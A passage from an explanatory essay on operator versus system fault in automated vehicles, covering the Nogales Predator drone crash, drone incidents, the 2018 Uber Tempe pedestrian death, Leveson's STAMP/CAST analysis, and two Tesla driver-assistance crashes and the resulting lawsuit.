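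The software also had no control over the fuel valve, so it could not undo the shutdown. The aircraft was now running on its battery and, to save power, had switched off the satellite link that should have served as a backup. It had also switched off the transponder, which gives air traffic controllers an aircraft's identity and altitude. Each of these automatic responses makes some sense on its own, but together they left no way to recover from a mistake that moving one lever might have corrected.

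People had also made some poor choices about the lost-link routine before the emergency. The pilot who set up the flight entered a lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, and nobody raised it when the aircraft moved to an area that needed a higher one. A contractor chose the route's points on an internet satellite map, and the agency checked them with the same map, parts of which were one to three years old. If nobody regained contact, the aircraft could not land and would eventually run out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route. The board wanted future routines to end in a safe crash zone. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* describes how a newer aircraft, Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, looks for a clear landing spot if several systems fail.

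Air traffic controllers did not know where the Predator was going either. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, explains that they expected it to fly home, as it had after earlier lost links. The agency operating the aircraft had changed the route without telling them, and the pilot reported the lost link but not the route. A supervisor waited about 45 minutes for news of a landing. The manager of the control centre did not at first count the crash as an aircraft accident, because nobody had boarded the aircraft. This was a fair reading of the rules, since the NTSB's own definition of an accident required that someone had boarded with the intention of flight.

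### What each party could have known

The pilot probably had time to read the checklist at the console before the switch. The autopilot was holding altitude, speed and heading, so the aircraft would most likely have flown on steadily while the screen was frozen. The technician was also there to help, but the pilot did not ask for help with the checklist.

The pilot's training helps explain the omission. The pilot had 519 hours on the Predator A, whose console has no condition lever to match, and only 27 on the Predator B. Someone used to the older aircraft could easily have followed the familiar routine without noticing that it lacked a step. The pilot's training form listed ground and air handover procedures among five events the pilot had not completed, and the records contained no specific training in switching consoles. An official still in training at the agency had verbally approved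 the pilot to fly, but only with an instructor in the station. Ten days after the crash, the Air Force representative who reviewed such training refused to approve the pilot because the training was incomplete.

After the switch, the crew had just over two minutes before they lost the telemetry. A pilot on board would probably have heard the engine stop and felt the loss of thrust. The pilot on the ground had to learn of it from a console set up for a camera operator, with no engine data on its upper display. The lower display mixed the engine warning with several others in no order of urgency. The alarm used the same tone for every fault, and the technician who heard it thought it meant the satellite link had been lost. Signal delay, which can also be a problem for remote pilots, probably mattered little here because the crew were using a direct radio link.

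The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine after a quick diagnosis. In July 2004, the crew of a very similar aircraft operated by the US Coast Guard had restarted its engine after switching control positions and cutting off the fuel.

General Atomics therefore had 21 months between the two shutdowns to change the console. A log in the station also listed 16 lockups since December 2005. The company and the agency treated these as routine and dealt with them by turning the power off and on. The board pointed out that swapping the processor cards before the last flight may only have moved the fault to the backup console.

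The agency was responsible for supervising the company but lacked staff with the engineering and maintenance expertise to do so. The FAA had limited authority over government aircraft and had temporarily waived the requirement for the agency to certify the Predator as airworthy, citing national security and experience with similar aircraft. The parties with months to act were better placed to find the hazard than a pilot with 27 hours on the aircraft, although the pilot was the last person who could have prevented the shutdown.

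### Pilot error or bad design?

The board found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the lack of an instructor in the station. A finding of probable cause is meant to help prevent another accident and does not settle legal blame. The board listed as contributing factors the repeated and unresolved lockups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and the "operator's inadequate surveillance" of the program, where "operator" means the agency, not the pilot.

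The lever's double function does not appear at either level. Yet the board wrote to the agency that this design could cause "an unsafe condition", and the first of its 17 recommendations to the agency was to have General Atomics prevent inadvertent engine shutdowns. Someone who read only the probable cause would miss what was probably the most useful lesson. Early news coverage was even simpler. FlightGlobal began its report on the board's preliminary information by stating that "Operator error caused" the crash.

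There is a good argument for pilot error. Many aircraft controls are dangerous in the wrong position, which is why pilots have checklists, and this checklist covered the hazard. The pilot had it within reach and was in no immediate danger. Mark Rosenker, the board's chairman, said "The pilot is still the pilot" in defense of holding remote pilots to the usual standard.

But the design allowed a likely omission to cause an engine failure. People under pressure skip steps, so a design that relies only on memory or a checklist will sometimes fail. A change proposed after the crash would block the transfer whenever the lever positions did not match. With that change, the pilot could have made the same omission and lost only a few seconds. The board could not judge the change in 2007 because the agency and the company had not yet released the details. Rosenker also criticized the equipment, saying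 that repeated console lockups "would never be tolerated in the cockpit of a manned aircraft".

The 2004 shutdown supports the argument about design, since a different crew, working for a different agency, had run into the same problem. But two events do not show how often crews made the mistake. To work that out, we would also need to know how many times crews switched consoles safely. A third case is weaker evidence because it involved a different control. The U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released* describes a crash in August 2006 in which a pilot tried to raise the landing gear, pressed the wrong switch and shut off the engine. The Air Force investigators called this pilot error. The crash suggests a wider weakness in these consoles but is little help in judging the lever.

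Operator fault and system fault explain different parts of the accident. Skipping the checklist was an operator fault, though poor training and the instructor's absence make the pilot less to blame. The failure to restart the engine was mainly a system fault, because the console made it too hard for the pilot to see what had happened. The shutdown required both the skipped checklist and a design that let this omission stop the engine, so the but-for test cannot rank the two causes. The design deserves more attention in preventing another crash, because engineers can fix the console once, whereas every new pilot has to remember the checklist.

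### One pilot and 500 drones

After the Nogales crash, the board doubted that a single pilot was enough for one Predator in an emergency, and it asked the agency to have a backup available. Some operations since then have instead given one pilot many aircraft. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* on a light show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024 describes one remote pilot in command of 500 small drones.

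Shortly before the show, about five drones would not accept their launch data. About five minutes before the start, the crew connected the whole fleet to the network and rebooted it. All but two drones then showed green, and the crew removed those two. But nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths, so drones could evidently show green without the right instructions. The layout of the show was also 7° out of line, which put the fence, a software boundary, too close to the audience. The crew had also set the fence to 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1 metre.

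The drones collided soon after take-off, and one flew into the crowd and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). The pilot let the remaining drones finish the show, judging this safer than going through the steps to pause it, and they landed without further trouble. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the board blamed configuration errors and poor oversight.

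The wrong settings in Orlando affected the whole fleet, rather than one aircraft as in Nogales, and no pilot could have corrected hundreds of drones individually in flight. The pilot's best chance to prevent harm came before launch, so an investigator has to ask what the software checked and how much time the crew had. The Predator checklist had already called for a second person. Sky Elements, the company involved in Orlando, proposed having a second person verify the steps, allowing more time on site and giving its pilots more training.

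More automation can prevent pilot error, but the aircraft may still crash. In December 2024 two Amazon drones on test flights in Oregon shut off their propellers more than 200 feet up because their sensors misread rain as the ground. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) attributes this to a software update that had made the sensors more sensitive to rain. The system fault was much clearer than at Nogales because no pilot had left a lever in the wrong place.

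Running a fleet also creates duties that go beyond any one flight. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the board's records, gives the times. Amazon's ground crew scanned the area for obstacles at 06:58, and workers put up the crane between 07:30 and 08:00. The first drone hit it at 09:49. The second took off at 09:56 and hit it about two minutes later. Amazon would have saved the second drone if it had stopped launches as soon as the first disappeared. That decision belongs more to the company than to a pilot watching a single flight, and drone rules are beginning to shift duties toward companies too.

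## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: the person supervising and the company behind

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with an automated test vehicle. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself while the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

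The operator's apparent fault in Tempe was to stop watching the road. This is harder to judge than the Nogales pilot's skipped checklist item, because a good supervisor and a bad one both do almost nothing for most of a trip. There was little doubt about what happened, however, because the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on data from the driving software, video of the road and the operator, and phone records.

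### The last six seconds

The car was doing about 44 mph in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was crossing from the left, at a place with no crosswalk. The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
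| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a "goal" typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object and never built up the few seconds of sideways movement that would have shown she was crossing. It also gave pedestrians no goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted such a crossing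 from her movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it registered an emergency. Uber's engineers had designed it to hold back hard braking for one second at this point, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator received no alert when that second began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, an alert sounded and the software started to slow the car gently. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, having slowed to that speed mainly to turn right at the next junction.

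### Why the car did not brake

The one-second delay sounds decisive, but it probably wasn't. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s², and had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. Reaching full braking therefore took

$$\frac{7}{5} = 1.4 \text{ s},$$

and only 1.2 seconds remained. If the software had started braking at once, it would have taken about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or 8 mph, off the car's speed. Depending on how much the car was already slowing for the turn, it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. Under the but-for test, then, the delay by itself did not cause the collision, though it made the impact harder.

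It mattered more that the software discarded an object's earlier positions when it changed the object's class. Uber later simulated the crash with its software of September 2018, which kept those positions and allowed for pedestrians who cross between junctions. In the simulation, the car identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking with more than 4 seconds left. Uber was testing its own repaired software, so the test was hardly neutral, but a car at that speed can easily stop in the distance available.

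The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

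By December 2018, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking commands took priority. The incompatibility was real, but engineers solved it within nine months, and until then the car depended on its operator.

### What the operator was doing

Uber required its operators to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, watch the road and the software, and take over in an emergency. They also had to record unusual events on a tablet. An inward-facing camera showed that Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The final glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road.

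It is less certain what she was looking at. Before the trip she had put a phone at the bottom of the console, out of the camera's view, and streaming records show that her account played a television show throughout the drive. The board concluded that she was looking at this phone. Vasquez had told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat and she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's data contradict her claim that she was using it. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later gave a different account, in which the work phone was on her right knee, showing a messaging program for Uber staff, and the personal phone with the show was on the passenger seat.

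The discrepancy matters somewhat for blame, because reading an employer's messages is a different sort of lapse from watching television, even though Uber banned operators from using phones at all. It doesn't change the cause of the crash, since in both accounts she was not looking at the road.

Someone who was watching would probably have had time to stop. The board found nothing blocking the view, although even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg until the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet (74 m) from the point of impact. At 44 mph, with the grip that police measured on that road, the car needed about

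$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.7^2}{2 \times 9.0} \approx 21 \text{ m}$$

to stop. The driver could therefore have waited for another 53 m, or about 2.7 seconds, before braking fully. The board gave a stricter limit of 1.9 seconds, apparently by subtracting the time the car takes to stop from the 3.9 seconds available. That is too cautious, because a braking car covers less ground than one at full speed.

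### The board's findings on the company

The board gave the probable cause as the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

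Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then introduced the tablet, which made recording simpler, and gave both tasks to the person in the driver's seat. This let the company run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The board pointed out that the second person could also have spotted a hazard, and that their presence reminded the driver to pay attention.

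Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they still found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Company policy called for dismissal, but Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The 18 cases show that Uber knew the ban was not enough, but they can't be used to estimate how common phone use was, because the company mostly checked people it already suspected.

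Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also managed safety.

As at Nogales, the board named the last person in the chain as the probable cause and listed the organisation among the contributing factors. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that this ranking contradicts the board's own analysis, which explained how dozens of uneventful trips wear down a supervisor's attention. The objection to the ranking is fair. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable", and the company was in a much better position to predict it than any one operator. But the ranking does not contradict the analysis, since a lapse can be predictable and still cause a crash. The ranking should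 not affect lawsuits for damages, since federal law bars using the board's reports as evidence in them.

### The criminal case

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to another county. That county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote a one-page letter concluding, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Polk also thought the video of the collision probably did not show events accurately, and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The case then went back to Maricopa County. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Meyer (2019).

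In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years and left open whether the offence would count as a felony or a misdemeanor. At the hearing the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. The defence asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car.

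Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, which means recklessly exposing someone to a serious risk and does not require proof that the defendant caused a death. Because of the plea, no jury had to decide whether an attentive operator would have saved Herzberg, or how far Uber's decisions reduced Vasquez's guilt. Vasquez also lacked the legal immunity that some newer laws give to a person in the driver's seat while a car drives itself.

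The prosecutor also said, according to 12News, that the company had relied on the defendant to be its "eyes and ears". That describes her duty, but also Uber's choice to depend on one person. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) treats the case as typical of a tendency to hold the users of automated vehicles responsible rather than the developers. According to the chapter, programmers can be criminally responsible only if they could have foreseen the risk and dealing with it was part of their job. Someone at Uber clearly foresaw this risk, because the company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to look out for jaywalkers. Its software, however, was not designed to account for them. The trainers may never have met the engineers who wrote the prediction code, which makes it hard to find one person to charge. Polk gave no reasons, so nobody outside that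 office can tell whether this was the obstacle to charging Uber.

### How well can people supervise?

People are bad at watching for rare events. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

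Consistently reliable automation can also make people worse at noticing its failures. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people a flight simulation in which they had to steer and manage fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges. They noticed only about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. When monitoring the automation was their only task, they noticed nearly all of the failures. People with several tasks seem to learn which one needs the least attention. This makes Uber's decision to have one operator both watch the road and use the tablet look worse, although the tablet was not what distracted Vasquez.

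A distracted supervisor also needs time to take over. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds, with individual studies ranging from less than one second to almost 20. People took longer when they were holding a device or doing another task that required looking. In most of the studies, drivers received a warning. Vasquez got hers 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone relying on it to prevent the crash.

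The article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect a backup driver to respond instantly. An operator who was already watching would have had around 2.7 seconds from the end of the curve, but she would also have had to realise that the car was not going to brake. Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, and an operator who waits to see whether the software will react loses some of that time.

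Experiments suggest that people supervising reliable automation can fail to prevent a crash even when they are looking straight at the hazard. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise highly reliable automation on a test track for about half an hour. The car then headed for a stationary vehicle or a large bag in its path. Although the researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, 21 of the 76 hit the object while looking at it. A pedestrian at night is a different hazard, so that rate does not necessarily apply to Tempe. But the result means that an operator who obeyed every rule might still have failed to save Herzberg.

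Vasquez can still be faulted for breaking a clear rule. Research on vigilance explains why attention drifts after a long dull period, but her stream was already running when the car reached the public road, and leaving a phone switched off doesn't take unusual concentration. The board called her behaviour "deliberate engagement in visual distraction" but also a typical effect of automation complacency, its term for poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails.

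Both descriptions may be partly right, because Uber asked two different things of its operators. Any operator could follow the ban on phones, and breaking it was an operator fault. It was much less realistic to expect one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving and then react within a couple of seconds. A design that depended on this was a system fault, and would have been one even if Vasquez had never turned on the show. She fits Madeleine Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone only in part, since she had more control over the outcome than the term implies.

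The problem has persisted as automation has improved. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, Krikorian (2026) describes crashing in a Tesla whose driver assistance had worked almost perfectly until then.

### Looking for causes above the operator

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model for analysing accidents like this one. The model, which she sets out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), treats safety as a problem of control. Regulators, managers, operators and software form a hierarchy. Each level has to keep the one below within limits, called safety constraints, and needs feedback on whether it is succeeding. An accident happens when the hierarchy as a whole fails to enforce those constraints.

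Every controller acts on a "process model", its information or beliefs about what it controls. A controller that works as intended can still do something dangerous if its process model is wrong. In Tempe, the software's model contained a stationary object where a woman was walking, and Uber's managers evidently believed that their operators were watching the road.

Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) turns the model into a procedure for investigators. CAST stands for Causal Analysis based on System Theory and has five steps:

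1. Collect the facts and identify the hazard and the constraints that should have prevented it.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. Examine what each part of the structure did, and why this made sense to the people involved at the time.
4. Look for weaknesses that run through the whole structure, such as poor communication or changes that eroded safety.
5. Recommend improvements.

The third step is meant to counter hindsight, which makes a bad decision look more obviously wrong than it did at the time. The facts the NTSB reported are enough to fill in most of the structure for the Tempe crash.

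| Level | Constraint | How it failed | Why this may have seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal regulator | Developers should show that their tests are safe | It invited voluntary safety reports and did not assess them | The technology was new and hard to measure, and strict rules might have held it back |
| Arizona | Only well-managed tests should use public roads | It required no application or safety plan | There was a licensed driver in the seat |
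| Uber | No single failure should be able to kill someone | It removed the second operator, seldom checked the first and switched off the factory braking | The tablet made recording easier, the radars interfered, and the fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times |
| Operator | Watch the road and take over in an emergency | She looked away for about five of the last six seconds | She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself |
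| Software | Keep clear of people | It discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and delayed braking | It followed its design, which aimed to avoid false alarms |

Some entries in the last column are better supported than others. Uber told investigators why it made its decisions about the tablet, the radars and the false alarms, but the reasons given for Arizona and for Vasquez are inferences. Uber's managers could also point to a fairly good record. In 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving their cars in autonomous mode before Tempe, another vehicle hit the test car. But those figures were little evidence of how the software would respond to a pedestrian in the middle of the road.

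The table shows that most levels relied on the operator. Arizona imposed few requirements because someone was at the wheel. The engineers could accept delayed braking because the operator was supposed to step in. The managers then removed the colleague who might have kept the operator alert. Each decision may have been defensible alone, but together they left human supervision as the only safeguard, and experiments had shown it to be unreliable.

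Feedback was also missing. Uber had video of its operators looking away, but no routine for passing it to anyone who could act on it. Its operators often encountered jaywalkers, but the software made no allowance for them. Arizona had no way to learn about either problem. Outside the control structure, the city had laid a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway across the median, next to signs telling people not to cross. It replaced the path with rocks after the crash.

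Critics often object that this kind of analysis can excuse individuals. Investigators who ask why a decision seemed reasonable to the person who made it will usually find an answer, even for someone who streamed television at the wheel. The analysis also has no natural stopping point, since the regulator was under pressure too, as were the politicians above it. A company could welcome the conclusion that the system as a whole failed, rather than anyone in particular.

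Leveson answers that preventing accidents and assigning blame are different tasks. An investigator who wants to prevent the next crash needs to know why Vasquez looked down, and explaining this does not excuse her. Investigators looking for someone to blame also tend to stop once they find that person, and witnesses who fear punishment tell them less.

This is mostly convincing, but the two tasks draw on the same evidence. What people can realistically supervise affects both how engineers should design the car and how harshly a court should judge the supervisor. A wider analysis can also increase the blame on some of those involved. Uber's managers look more culpable when the account includes the 18 earlier phone violations than when it starts six seconds before impact.

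Still, Uber added safeguards without waiting for a verdict. When it resumed testing in December 2018, 21 months before prosecutors charged Vasquez, it put two people in each car, left the factory braking system on and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

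## Two Tesla crashes in which the driver pressed the accelerator

The operator in Tempe did almost nothing in the seconds that mattered, but in two later crashes the drivers pressed the accelerator, and their cars recorded it. Both had already switched on their Tesla's driver assistance, and pressing the accelerator overrode at least part of it.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, reached for it and went through a T-junction at about 62 mph. His car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple who had got out of it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. On 19 June 2026, a Model 3 using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a newer form of Tesla's driver assistance, ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph. It hit a house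 and killed Martha Avila, 76, in her front room.

A jury divided the blame for the first crash between McGee and Tesla. News reports on the second have mostly blamed the driver, although investigators have not yet determined the cause.

### What the pedal overrides

Autopilot in McGee's car combined cruise control that kept a distance from traffic ahead with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The car also had a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The fullest account of how these functions behaved is in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida wrote a few weeks before the verdict.

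On a road like this one, the cruise control would not go above 45 mph. McGee overrode that limit by pressing the accelerator and took the car up to 62 mph, while Autosteer kept steering. If he had released the pedal, the cruise control would have resumed at its set speed. He never pressed the pedal more than 20 percent of the way down, and both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged at that level. They disagreed about whether pressing the pedal also turned off the car's automatic speed control and emergency braking.

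When a driver has overridden the cruise control for six seconds, the dashboard shows a message that the cruise control will not brake. McGee's car displayed this message 66 seconds before the crash. Then, 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off with no reason given and showed another visual alert. At 62 mph, the car was about 46 m from impact. With the grip that police measured in Tempe, it would have needed about 43 m to stop, so McGee would have had to brake within about a tenth of a second. One silent message is a weak warning that the car will no longer brake, especially when it is still steering.

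Much less is known about Katy. The NTSB released a preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), on 15 July and may still change it. The report says that the driver "had engaged" Full Self-Driving at the time of the crash, but had also overridden it beforehand by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. Both statements can be true. Pressing the pedal may have overridden only the speed control, as in Key Largo, and left the software steering. Or it may have ended the software's control altogether, in which case "engaged" means only that the driver had switched the system on. The board has not reported which functions stayed on or what alerts or messages the car gave the driver. The evidence about Autopilot can't settle these questions, because the Katy car was six model years newer and its accelerator was fully pressed.

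| | Key Largo, 2019 | Katy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autopilot | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| Accelerator | No more than 20% | 100% |
| Speed | About 62 mph; the system's own limit there was 45 | Over 70 mph; the street's limit was 30 |
| Functions still on after the press | Steering; the parties dispute emergency braking | Not yet reported |
| What the car told the driver | That it would not brake, 66 seconds before impact; that Autopilot had shut off, 1.65 seconds before | Not yet reported |
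| Driver's account | Looked down for a dropped phone; expected the car to avoid a parked one | Passed out while using the system |
| Attribution so far | Jury: driver 67%, Tesla 33%; Tesla has appealed | Prosecutors have charged the driver; the NTSB has not determined the cause |

### Whether the press caused the crash

In Katy it very probably did. The street ends at a junction where drivers have to turn right. To take a turn with a radius of, say, 15 m at 70 mph, a car would need a sideways acceleration of

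$$\frac{v^2}{r} = \frac{31.3^2}{15} \approx 65 \text{ m/s}^2,$$

which is about seven times what ordinary tyres can provide. Even if the software was still steering, it could not have made the turn. Without the press, the car would presumably have arrived at something closer to 30 mph and had a reasonable chance of getting round.

It is less clear that pressing the accelerator caused the Key Largo collision. If McGee had reached for his phone but kept his foot off the accelerator, the car would have continued at 45 mph towards a stop sign that he knew Autopilot would not obey. Tesla maintains that emergency braking in 2019 responded only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and the Tahoe was off the road and side-on. If Tesla is right, the car might well have hit the Tahoe anyway, with about half the energy. The lower speed might have saved Benavides. It would also have given McGee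 more time to look up, since the junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance the car would cover in 15 seconds at 45 mph and 11 seconds at 62. Even so, pressing the accelerator may not pass the but-for test as a cause of the collision, whereas looking away from the road clearly does.

The phone is therefore better evidence of operator fault than the pedal. This weakens the repeated claim by Tesla and its supporters that McGee overrode the car's safety features. Pressing the accelerator could have prevented the car from braking only if it would otherwise have braked. If the car could not respond to a vehicle in that position, the override increased the speed of the crash and left McGee less time to react, but it did not disable a feature that would have helped.

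### The case against Tesla

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. Bloom dismissed their claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation but let a jury decide whether the car's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn of its risks. McGee had admitted that he was not driving safely. Bloom held that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

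Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. The plaintiffs argued that the Model S did not adequately limit where drivers could use Autopilot, monitor the driver, or brake for obstacles and warn of them.

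The argument about location rested largely on Tesla's manual, which described Autosteer as intended only for highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver. Card Sound Road, where McGee crashed, was a two-lane rural road with little lighting, and people often walked or parked along it. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot there anyway. The plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, argued that Tesla could easily have prevented such use in 2019, and pointed to at least two other manufacturers that had restricted their systems.

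The evidence on monitoring was probably the most damaging to Tesla. The car judged attention by measuring force on the steering wheel. If a driver ignored three warnings, a "strikeout" disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often restored Autopilot by pulling over and shifting into Park and then back into Drive, and on average he had it back within two and a half minutes. On the day of the crash, he had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla's records showed this pattern, but the company did not seriously restrict his use of the system. Uber had likewise kept a phone ban that it knew its operators were breaking, but Tesla's records concerned the same driver who later crashed.

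Moore proposed that each strikeout should have disabled Autopilot for a week. If this rule had applied to the strikeout earlier in the final drive, Autopilot would have been off at the junction. Tesla replied that the rule would also have changed events before that drive, so McGee might have served a suspension in March, behaved better afterwards and reached the junction with Autopilot available. Bloom called this argument persuasive but thought the jury should weigh it. She reasoned that either the threat of a suspension would have made McGee drive more carefully or a suspension would have left him without Autopilot. That is plausible, although a generally more careful driver could still drop a phone at a dangerous moment.

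Moore also relied on conversations with Tesla owners about suspensions, without recording names or dates. Bloom agreed that these were hardly an empirical study but allowed the opinion because engineers may testify from experience. She added that Tesla could not easily deny the value of week-long suspensions after introducing them itself.

The other main expert, Mary Cummings, argued that McGee had become complacent and misunderstood what Autopilot could do. But she conceded she could not know whether he would have picked up his phone in a car without Autopilot, and she had no data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. The plaintiffs' experts also accepted that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. Their evidence makes it likely that Autopilot encouraged his inattention over three months, but it gives much weaker support for the claim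 that a different design would have changed what he did when the phone fell.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida recorded that the car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but did not sound an alarm or brake. This suggests a system fault, although Moore never firmly concluded that the emergency braking should have activated, and Tesla had an explanation for the detection.

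The claim about warnings depended on what McGee thought the car would do. He accepted that he was responsible for driving and knew that Autopilot would not stop for signs or traffic lights, but he testified that he expected it to stop for a parked car. He had an obvious motive to say this, though he had also admitted much that hurt his case. Bloom let the claim go ahead partly because drivers might find it hard to learn about Autopilot's risks from a manual on the car's touchscreen.

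The plaintiffs also relied on statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. In 2016 Musk said that the radar would let the car brake for anything large or dense, and that this would probably work better with Autopilot on. There is no evidence that McGee heard these statements, but they help explain why an ordinary buyer might have shared his expectations.

### The case for blaming the driver alone

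Tesla (2025) set out its defence at length in a post-trial motion, and business groups have repeated much of it on appeal. McGee said after the crash that he had been looking down, and agreed that nothing had stopped him from avoiding it. Even the plaintiffs' side accepted that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash. He knew the road and had braked for that stop sign dozens of times. Other drivers have run the sign without Autopilot.

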